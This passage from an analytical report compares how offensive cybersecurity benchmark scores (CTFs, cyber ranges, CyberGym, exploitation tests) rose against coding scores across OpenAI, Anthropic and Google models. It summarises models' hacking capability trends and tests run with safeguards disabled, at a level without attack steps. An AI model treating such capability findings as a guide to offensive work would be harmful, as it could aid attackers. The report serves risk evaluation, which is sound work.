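The difference was smaller but in the same direction on short, self-contained coding problems. On 18 from OpenAI's job interviews, o3-mini scored 92% and GPT-4.5 scored 79%, though so few problems make this suggestive at most. A hard CTF may resemble these problems more than it resembles fixing a bug in a large codebase, because the solver often needs a chain of deductions in which one mistake ruins the rest.

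### How much more did CTFs gain?

Both CTF and coding scores rose steeply from o3-mini to o3. Professional CTF scores went from 21% to 59%, and collegiate scores from 21% to 68%. The average CTF gain across the three levels is 1.80 in log-odds. o3-mini has three repository-coding scores, and the coding gain and $D$ (the security gain minus the coding gain) both depend on which one is the baseline.

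| SWE-bench score used for o3-mini | Coding gain to o3 | $D$ from published scores | $D$ with CTFs converted to single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (Agentless) | 1.25 | +0.55 | +0.04 |
| 49.3% (later chart) | 0.83 | +0.97 | +0.46 |
| 61% (internal tools) | 0.36 | +1.45 | +0.94 |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because OpenAI used the internal tools for o3 as well. The first row compares o3-mini without these tools to o3 with them. For o3-mini alone, changing the scaffold added 22 points, almost as much as the improvement from o1 to o3. If each CTF level has about 35 challenges, the 95% margin on $D$ is roughly ±0.7. With that margin, CTF scores rose clearly more than repository coding scores in the second and third rows of published scores, but not in the first.

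The CTF scores are pass@12 and the SWE-bench scores are pass@1, which can exaggerate the CTF gain. The right-hand column corrects for this. If all the challenges at one level were equally hard, a 21% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would mean a success rate of about 2% per attempt, and a 68% chance would mean about 9%. The gain between those single-attempt rates is 1.61 in log-odds, compared with 2.08 for the published scores. The conversion cuts the average CTF gain across the three levels from 1.80 to 1.29.

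Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the true correction could be smaller or much larger. In an extreme case, o3 might have solved many new challenges only once in 16 runs, which would greatly raise pass@12 but barely change pass@1. OpenAI also says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a single success counts as a full solve.

Three other differences could have affected the result:

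- OpenAI gave o3-mini at most 60 rounds of tool use per CTF attempt. It states no limit for GPT-4.5 or o3. If o3 had more rounds, some of its gain came from the extra time.
- The CTF challenges are public, and people often publish solutions after a competition. OpenAI left out results with web browsing because a model could look up the answers, but this doesn't help if a model read them in training. SWE-bench has the same weakness.
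- The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified hold coding scores down. If no model could pass the 16% of tasks with serious faults, removing them would raise the coding gain in the middle row from 0.83 to about 1.18, and $D$ would shrink accordingly.

OpenAI used the 477 of 500 SWE-bench tasks that worked reliably on its own systems, but this check evidently didn't remove the unfair tests. The problem is less serious for o3-mini and o3 than for later models, because o3-mini and o3 scored further below the ceiling.

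Competition coding scores rose at least as much as CTF scores over the same period. OpenAI's gpt-oss chart lists o3's Codeforces rating as 2706, 633 points above o3-mini's, but only o3 could use tools. Tools added 159 points to the larger gpt-oss model's rating and 286 to the smaller one's. Subtracting one or the other from o3's lead leaves 347 to 474 points, or 2.0 to 2.7 in log-odds on the Elo convention. The CTF gain was 1.80 in log-odds before any correction for the number of attempts.

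### Better execution

OpenAI credits o3's CTF gains to better tool use and better use of long attempts. The better tool use also shows in OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where the model has to break into several connected computers to reach a goal rather than solve one puzzle.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini on two ranges, one modelled on a small online retailer and an easier one with two machines. It gave the models only the goal, the goal with a rough plan, or part of the solution code. No model solved either range without the code. With it, o3 and o4-mini solved both ranges with reasonably high accuracy, while o1 and o3-mini solved only the easier one and sometimes failed to read the code properly.

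A model that is given the code has little left to discover. It mainly has to follow instructions and run complicated commands correctly, and o3 and o4-mini were better at this. OpenAI says they also stayed focused on the goal more readily. A good part of the improvement on security tasks therefore seems to have been general competence at working on a computer.

That competence should help with software too, and on one test it helped a lot. In OpenAI PRs, the model must reproduce code changes that OpenAI staff made. o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspects this was because it followed instructions poorly and kept trying to call a tool that didn't exist. o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. This jump is at least as striking as the one on professional CTFs, and the test uses private code, but o3-mini's 0% probably reflects a basic fault.

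Scores on other coding tests changed much less. On PaperBench, in which a model must reproduce recent AI research papers from scratch, o3 scored 18% and o1 23%. The finding that CTF scores rose more than repository-coding scores therefore applies to SWE-bench Verified, but not to every kind of software work.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out reasoning training as the cause, because the company trained o3 to use tools within its chain of thought. On contest problems, o3 often writes a simple, slow program and checks its faster solution against it. OpenAI staff had designed a similar procedure by hand for o1-ioi, the specialised contest version of o1, but o3 learned its version during reinforcement learning. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. In a later test with the same problems and limit, o3 scored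 about 396, enough for a gold medal.

The same habit appeared in a separate security test. Irregular observed that when the models had a target system's source code, they occasionally built their own copy of the system, which was easier to experiment on. Checking ideas against a working copy is useful in both security work and programming, and the models could plausibly have learned it through reinforcement learning on ordinary programming.

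### Pattern Labs' test of o3

Irregular ran that security test under its former name, Pattern Labs. The test covered three skills: avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company found that o3 solved challenges that o3-mini had not and did better on those that both models could solve.

| Model | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Evading detection | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws |
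|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 of 19 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 4 | 51% | 29% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 14 of 19 | 9 of 13 | 0 of 4 | 51% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 51% | 49% | 35% |

The last three columns give average success rates over repeated attempts, which are closer to pass@1 than OpenAI's figures are. They are lower than o3's pass@12 scores on OpenAI's CTFs, but the number of attempts may not fully explain the gap because the challenges also differ.

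Pattern Labs' test also showed that o3 had improved, but not that it was much better than o4-mini. o3 led by 18 points on OpenAI's professional CTFs, but in Pattern Labs' test each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges, and o4-mini did slightly better at finding and exploiting flaws. The two models were also only a point apart on SWE-bench Verified. o3 may have done better on OpenAI's CTFs because, as the larger model, it remembered more about public challenges. The difference between the two tests could also be chance, since 36 challenges are too few to distinguish two similar models.

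The models still struggled with long attempts. According to Irregular, they sometimes found information they needed to get further into a system and then ignored it. They also mistook small setbacks for serious failures and abandoned strategies that were working. The improvement that OpenAI credits to longer attempts was therefore limited. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

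### GPT-5 and the start of direct security training

OpenAI's CTF scores had been rising rapidly, but OpenAI found no improvement over earlier releases with GPT-5, released in August 2025. o3 still had the best score on professional challenges. It had failed 41% of them, so the benchmark was not saturated. OpenAI reported modest improvements on software and AI research tasks, a group that includes SWE-bench Verified, so for this step alone, coding gained slightly more than CTFs.

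In Pattern Labs' tests, the average success rate in network attacks rose from 29% with o3 to 49% with GPT-5, while results for the other two skills changed little. GPT-5 may have improved more at moving through an unfamiliar system than at solving puzzles. Results from OpenAI's own cyber ranges don't support this, because the main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of the five without hints.

The smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better on the ranges. It solved one of them without hints, in 2 of 30 attempts, and with hints it was the first model to break into the online retailer. OpenAI thinks the larger model did worse because it usually stopped sooner. If so, how long a model keeps working can matter more than its size, and a score can understate what a model would achieve if it kept going.

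GPT-5 did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High. It reported that GPT-5.5 was more capable in cybersecurity than GPT-5.4 but still below "Critical", the top level. These classifications are judgements about risk, so they do not show how much the models improved in cybersecurity or whether their coding improved as much.

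OpenAI was training models directly on security work by August 2026 at the latest. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol trained further on tasks such as finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. It offered the model only to approved security professionals. OpenAI probably began this kind of training with the previous model in that line, GPT-5.5-Cyber, or earlier.

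The start date matters because direct training could also explain any later gain in hacking scores. OpenAI describes o3's training as general reinforcement learning on chains of thought and diverse data, and doesn't mention security tasks. This doesn't prove that there were none, but o3's gain is the last large CTF gain in the series that one can credit to general training with some confidence. The cause of any gains by the models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 is uncertain, because even a model that OpenAI sells as general-purpose may have had some security training.

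Comparing GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of how much the extra training added. The specialised model did better on ExploitGym, which requires turning known flaws into working exploits, and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another internal test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI blames its shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, with the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

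Direct training helped with some of the skills it targeted, but a strong general model could match or beat the specialised model on others. The results probably make the specialised model look slightly better than it is, since it tends to use more tokens. It also refuses far less often, completing 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% even with the outer safeguards removed. Some of the difference between two such models on a hacking test could therefore come from refusals rather than ability.

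The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, attributes much of the progress in 2026 to general improvement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. If that is right, models should have improved at long coding tasks and long hacking tasks at about the same time. The institute reached this view before it tested OpenAI's next generation of models.

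### Zero Energy

The sharpest change in any security result for OpenAI's models came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

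*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network and had expected it to last much longer. It saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

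The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfiguration in the range gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The results therefore overstate what the public could do with these models, and may overstate how secure the network was. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, neither problem explains why it failed.

On a long task, a model can go from no successes to all successes without a huge leap in ability. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps in a row and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete the attack about 0.5% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would complete it about 61% of the time. Real models can recover from some errors, so these numbers are only illustrative. Zero Energy also tested what GPT-5.6 Sol was bad at. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports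 that the model had clear limitations against well-defended targets and that its performance declined on tasks that require coherent work over a long period.

Tests with many separate challenges measure the change better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, which requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks from planning to execution.

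| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.35 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.89 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.14 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.36 |

Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "elite" challenges. The gains are large for a single generation, but most are smaller than the average CTF gain from o3-mini to o3. That comparison mixes different tests and numbers of attempts, so it shows only that the Astra jump was not clearly unprecedented.

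Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the AI Security Institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy and Irregular's tests don't include a matching coding test, so they give no value for $D$. SWE-bench Verified can't provide a value either, because faulty tasks limit how high a model can score, and the best scores were already close to that limit before these models existed. To find out whether coding performance changed as sharply, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would each need to make many attempts at a software project that is as long and demanding as Zero Energy and has a clear test of success.

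## Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to the Mythos and Fable releases

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored about 13 points higher than its predecessor on repository coding but solved only one more Cybench task. The big rise in Cybench scores came seven to nine months later, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, when coding scores were rising slowly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview improved sharply at both coding and hacking. It improved about as much at coding as at reproducing known software flaws, though it may have improved more at writing full exploits.

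### Two modes in one model

Claude is a useful case because 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without a long chain of thought. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce "extended thinking" before it answers. Turning on extended thinking gives the same model more time, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025).

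The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking, is a better non-reasoning control than 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. Using only a command line and a file editor, it scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repository coding, up from the previous best of 45%. OpenAI's o1 later scored 48% in a different scaffold. Anthropic also noticed that 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. These habits evidently didn't require o1-style reasoning training.

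Two changes between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet could explain differences in their scores. The newer model added extended thinking, and Anthropic says it also has "action scaling", an improved ability to keep calling tools and responding to the results until an open-ended task is done. On OSWorld, which tests how well models use a computer through its screen, 3.7 Sonnet started only slightly ahead of 3.5 Sonnet, and its lead grew as the models took more steps.

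The Claude series provides little evidence on competition coding. Anthropic says in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and computer science competition problems, and more for the tasks businesses use them for. The comparisons below therefore use repository coding and related agent tasks.

### Six releases side by side

The table gives Anthropic's Cybench and SWE-bench Verified scores. The SWE-bench scores are for single attempts, which Anthropic averaged over several runs for the later models.

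| Model | Cybench | Attempts per task | Thinking on Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | Thinking on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 41% (14 of 34) | several | not available | 49% | not available |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 44% (15 of 34) | several | not stated | 62.3% | off |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 56% (22 of 39), both | 30 | not stated | 72.5% and 72.7% | off |
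| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 60%; 76.5% | one; ten | not stated | 77.2% | on |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 82% | one | not stated | 80.9%; 80.6% | off; on |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 100% | one or 30 | off, with a "think" tool | 81.4% | not stated |

Sources give three different SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* gives 62.3%, which Data Phoenix notes was with extended thinking off. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives 63.7%, and Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3%. The highest score probably comes from generating several solutions and choosing among them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes using this method for the next generation, which raised Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%.

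Extended thinking did not help Claude 4 on SWE-bench. Anthropic's launch post gave each model's best score with or without thinking, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified came without it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports scores for both settings, and they are nearly equal. Opus 4.5 scored 51.6% with thinking and 52.0% without on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 1,865 problems. It scored 76.2% both ways on a version of SWE-bench with nine programming languages.

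Reasoning may still help with repository work when extended thinking is off, because the model can reason briefly between commands and keeps what it learned in training. Anthropic also gave 3.7 Sonnet a "planning tool" on SWE-bench.

### Coding rose first

In log-odds, the largest coding gain in this series came when extended thinking was introduced, while the largest Cybench gains came much later. As before, $D$ is the security gain minus the coding gain.

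| Step | Cybench gain | Attempts on Cybench | SWE-bench gain | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.12 | several | 0.54 | −0.42 |
| 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | several, then 30 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | at least 1.13 | 30 | 0.24 | at least +0.89 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 1.11 | one | 0.22 | +0.89 |

No single row is conclusive, because with 34 to 39 Cybench tasks, the 95% margin on each $D$ is about ±1. Anthropic also ran a slightly different subset of Cybench nearly every time.

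The first row may understate what 3.7 Sonnet gained in security. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that 3.7 Sonnet solved 17 of 36 other challenges, most of them custom-made, while 3.5 Sonnet solved 13. That is a gain of 0.46 in log-odds, close to the 0.54 on SWE-bench. The improvement was uneven, since 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of 8 web challenges but none of the four in reverse engineering or the four on ordinary networks. Anthropic blamed the model's web failures on general reasoning rather than a lack of security knowledge.

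It also solved 3 of 4 cryptography challenges, but Anthropic found that it lacked intuition for them and resorted to weak brute-force attempts. o1's advantage over 3.5 Sonnet in the joint government test had come largely from cryptography. The difference may reflect Anthropic's decision to put less weight on competition-style problems, though four challenges are too few to establish that.

A comparison that deliberately favors 3.7 Sonnet gives a firmer result for the period after that model. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of 37 Cybench tasks with ten attempts per task. Opus 4.5 solved 82% of 39 tasks with one attempt per task. The gain is 2.10 in log-odds, compared with 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified over the same nine months. $D$ is therefore at least 1.2, with a margin of about ±1.1.

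Faulty coding tests could undermine this result. If no model could pass the 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in which OpenAI found serious faults, the coding gain would be 2.2 and $D$ would fall to zero. But Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so models can pass many of those tasks by skill, luck or memory. If the highest achievable score were 95%, $D$ would be about 1.0.

Coding scores also rose slowly in late 2025 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which scores were still far below the maximum. With the same thinking budget, Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 57.8%, a gain of 0.31 in log-odds. The gain between the same two models on Cybench was 1.11. Faulty tests in SWE-bench therefore don't fully explain the slow rise in coding scores.

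### What changed in late 2025

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an "almost step-like improvement" on Cybench, of roughly 20 percentage points regardless of the number of attempts. Most of the gain came on medium and hard challenges, which took the first human team to solve them more than 21 minutes. TakeOverBench's copy of the leaderboard shows a similar gain, with scores of 35% for Sonnet 4, 38% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Sonnet 4.5. The gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is 0.82 in log-odds, more than three times the gain on SWE-bench.

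Extended thinking had been available since February, so its arrival alone can't explain a jump in September. Longer training on agent tasks is a more plausible cause. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic says the improvement in security scores "was to be expected" from general progress in coding and long agentic work. One Cybench challenge required the model to extract malware from recorded network traffic, decompile it and decrypt it. Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes, and Anthropic thinks a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

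Anthropic gives a competing explanation in *Building AI for cyber defenders*. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, the company assigned a small research team to improve Claude's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Anthropic credits this project with letting Sonnet 4.5 match or beat the larger Opus 4.1 at security. Cybench tests attack skills, but many of its challenges start with finding a flaw, so the defensive training could easily have raised Claude's scores on it.

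Anthropic's statements about general progress aren't strong evidence against that. In its Claude 4 card, published in May 2025, Anthropic calls the security results "within expectation for general improvements" and reports that, for the first time, a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance. The Opus 4.5 card, published six months later, contains almost the same sentence, including the claim that this was the first time. Both claims can't be true, so Anthropic apparently reused the wording and may have reused the explanation too.

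Other developers' models also improved at hacking, which suggests that there was a broader cause as well. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* tracks the leading models at each date on a fixed set of private tasks. On the hard ones, which require chaining several flaws or working out an undocumented protocol, the average success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Anthropic's project may have contributed to the rise on Cybench, but it can't explain an improvement across the industry unless other companies were doing the same thing.

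### Cybench runs out of room

Within about five months, Cybench went from a hard test to one that could no longer show improvement between models. AI World reports that the Opus 4.6 system card already called the benchmark saturated and that the model reached about 100% with 30 attempts per task. But *Section 3*, an online summary of the security chapter in the Mythos Preview card, lists 100% for single attempts, averaged over 30 trials. These accounts conflict on how often Opus 4.6 succeeds on one try, but both figures leave no room for a better model to score higher. Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten trials on each of 35 tasks.

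Part of the final rise came from a change in the choice of tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 89% on 35 tasks in the later chart, but 82% on 39 tasks in its own card. Dropping four tasks that the model never solved would by itself raise 82% to 91%. In the later tests, Anthropic turned extended thinking off but gave the models a "think" tool that let them reason between commands, so even the model that scored 100% could reason as it worked.

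CyberGym then became one of the main tests. It contains 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of a flaw, and must write an input that makes the program crash. Scores here also rose late, from 28.9% for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with a limit of $2 per attempt, to 66.6% for Opus 4.6 a few months later. The gain is 1.59 in log-odds, compared with 0.26 on SWE-bench Verified. The spending limit probably explains only a little of the gain, because Sonnet 4.5 averaged only $1.53 per attempt when Anthropic relaxed the limit.

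Scores on CyberGym soon approached the highest achievable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague for a model to identify the right one, and suggests that the true share is higher. Anthropic found that leading models could crash more than 95% of the programs if any flaw counted, not just the one described.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers both of its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Epoch AI, the card includes a private test based on OSS-Fuzz in which the model has to find flaws itself and is scored partly on exploiting them. In its launch post for Mythos 5, Anthropic also reported results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of the runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Models still have room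 to improve on these tests, but there are no scores for 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the tests can't extend the Cybench series back to the start of reasoning training.

### The Mythos step

Repository coding scores had almost stopped improving before Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview then scored more than 12 points higher than Opus 4.6. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, using the CyberGym scores in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* and Anthropic's coding scores.

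| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 66.6% | 83.1% | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 93.9% | 1.26 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 1.35 |

SWE-bench Pro is the best coding test to compare with CyberGym, because Opus 4.6 had plenty of room to improve on it. For these two tests, $D$ is −0.22. If CyberGym has a ceiling of 95%, its gain becomes 1.09 and $D$ is practically zero. But Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%, which lowers $D$ to −0.57 if there is no ceiling. These results therefore don't show that hacking improved more than coding. The settings also differed, since Anthropic ran Mythos Preview's coding tests with thinking at maximum effort and its security tests with only the "think" tool.

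Memorisation could have inflated Mythos Preview's coding scores. Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised, using both stricter and looser thresholds. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the card's capabilities chapter, the improvement remained at every threshold. *How good is Mythos?* still treats memorisation as a concern, but finds that the model was strongest on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead of the trend. On hacking tests, the paper finds that Mythos Preview was at most a few weeks ahead of the trend and level with GPT-5.5.

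Epoch AI reaches a different view on hacking, estimating that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. It notes that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of the model and that several of the tests were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview's lead was wider on new tests of exploitation. CyberGym only requires a model to crash a program. Anthropic found that earlier models rarely succeeded at the harder task of making a program run the attacker's own code, while Mythos Preview often did.

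A model's score on the hardest kind of exploitation can therefore jump even if its CyberGym score improves no more than its coding score. The jump could mean that exploitation skill grew unusually fast, or that a smaller improvement let the model complete a whole chain of steps, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

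### General improvement or security training

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these hacking skills, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It had earlier described Claude's success at CTF challenges as a byproduct of building generally useful assistants. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which covers work with Pattern Labs, gives an example of how this might happen. It reports that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when one failed, which would help with almost any long task.

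Coding scores jumped along with hacking scores, as expected if Anthropic is right. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, also fit the pattern. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the overall frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and it scored well below Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench.

The account is weaker for models that are equally good at coding. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5, a later model, rivals Fable 5 on many practical tasks, and that its largest gains over Opus 4.8 include agentic coding. Yet it lags in cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If leaving out some training holds back hacking skill while coding keeps improving, hacking skill does not follow automatically from coding skill.

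Model size may explain some of the gap. Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 had almost identical scores on SWE-bench Verified and identical scores on Cybench, but Opus 4 solved 31 of the 58 challenges in Anthropic's wider security set, while Sonnet 4 solved 25. The larger model may store more information about obscure software. Mythos Preview could have had the same advantage over the Opus models.

Anthropic's denial also does not rule out training in other security skills that help with hacking. The company had already trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws while avoiding advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview had similar training, Anthropic could truthfully say that it never taught the model to write exploits, even though a model that is better at finding flaws has more of them to exploit. Anthropic is more specific about Claude Sonnet 5, saying that it was not optimised for cyber capabilities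 and that any such skill probably comes from its general capabilities "rather than targeted training". Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, which could be because targeted training matters or because Sonnet 5 is a weaker model overall.

General improvement probably explains much of the rise in Mythos Preview's hacking scores, because its coding scores also rose sharply. It is a less convincing explanation for Sonnet 4.5, because its coding gain was small and Anthropic credits a security project for the jump in its Cybench score.

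## Gemini models from 2.0 to 4

Google released its first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, in December 2024, and used the same kind of training for the whole Gemini 2.5 family in 2025. From the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores on Google's most informative hacking benchmark rose about as much as repository coding scores, or somewhat less. The comparison is imprecise because the hacking benchmark has only 48 graded challenges. Gemini 3 Pro later solved nearly all of the benchmark's hard challenges but failed all 13 simulated multi-stage attacks.

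### Two sets of hacking challenges

Google tests its models' hacking skills under its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines the capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, describes two sets of CTF challenges. In both, the model can run commands and Python scripts, and Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt finds the flag.

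The older set has 76 easy challenges from a public collection called InterCode-CTF, 13 medium ones that Google wrote, and 13 hard ones from the training site Hack The Box. Google sets the easy challenges at the level of a college student, the medium ones at the level of a graduate student, and the hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional.

Google built the newer set, the "key skills" benchmark, by studying real attacks and asking experts which skills the attacks depend on. It settled on four: reconnaissance, writing security tools, using such tools, and staying hidden. Irregular supplied the challenges, which are private, so models are unlikely to have seen solutions in training.

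The table adds results from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A dash means Google's text gives no count.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | Google's own (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) | Key skills, easy | Key skills, medium | Key skills, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash (experimental) | — | — | — | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 |
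| 2.5 Pro | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| 3 Pro | — | — | — | — | — | 11 of 12 |

Google made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, after it first tested 2.5 Pro. So Deep Think's score of 4 out of 12 is not a decline from 2.5 Pro's 6 out of 12.

On the older set, Google found little change between the 2.0 and 2.5 generations, although coding scores more than doubled and the key skills results show that hacking ability also improved. The older set could measure almost none of that improvement because the models already solved nearly all of the easy and medium challenges, and the Hack The Box challenges were still too difficult.

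### From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* and the Deep Think card also give Google's coding scores for these models, shown below. "Multiple attempts" means the system may generate several solutions and choose one to submit.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | SWE-bench Verified, multiple attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro | 29.7% | 22.3% | 34.2% |
| 2.0 Flash | 29.1% | 21.4% | 34.2% |
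| 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 48.9% | 60.3% |
| 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 59.6% | 67.2% |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 87.6% | — | — |

Competition coding and repository coding scores rose together, as they did at OpenAI. Between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, LiveCodeBench rose by 1.27 in log-odds and SWE-bench Verified by 1.26 on single attempts. Reasoning training may explain these gains, since neither score had changed between 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. But Google also added more repository code to pre-training, assembled a varied set of engineering tasks for later training, and used more computing power and more tool-use environments in reinforcement learning.

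For hacking, 2.0 Flash has to be compared with 2.5 Pro, which is a higher product tier as well as a newer generation. 2.0 Flash solved 9 of the 48 key skills challenges and 2.5 Pro solved 27, a gain of 1.72 in log-odds. Between the same two models, the log-odds gain was 1.69 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.95 on LiveCodeBench. $D$, the security gain minus the coding gain, is +0.03 against repository coding (SWE-bench Verified) and −0.23 against competition coding (LiveCodeBench), each with a 95% margin of about ±1.

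Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the 2.0 models 10 to 30, which favors the newer model. If the typical numbers were 40 and 20, doubling 2.0 Flash's attempts could have raised its expected score from 19% to at most 34%, which assumes that all the challenges were equally hard for it. At 34%, the security gain would be 0.92 and $D$ against repository coding would be about −0.8. The real correction is probably smaller, because some challenges are far harder than others and extra attempts at those mostly fail too. Even so, the step from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro doesn't support the idea that hacking gained more than coding.

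### Two closer comparisons

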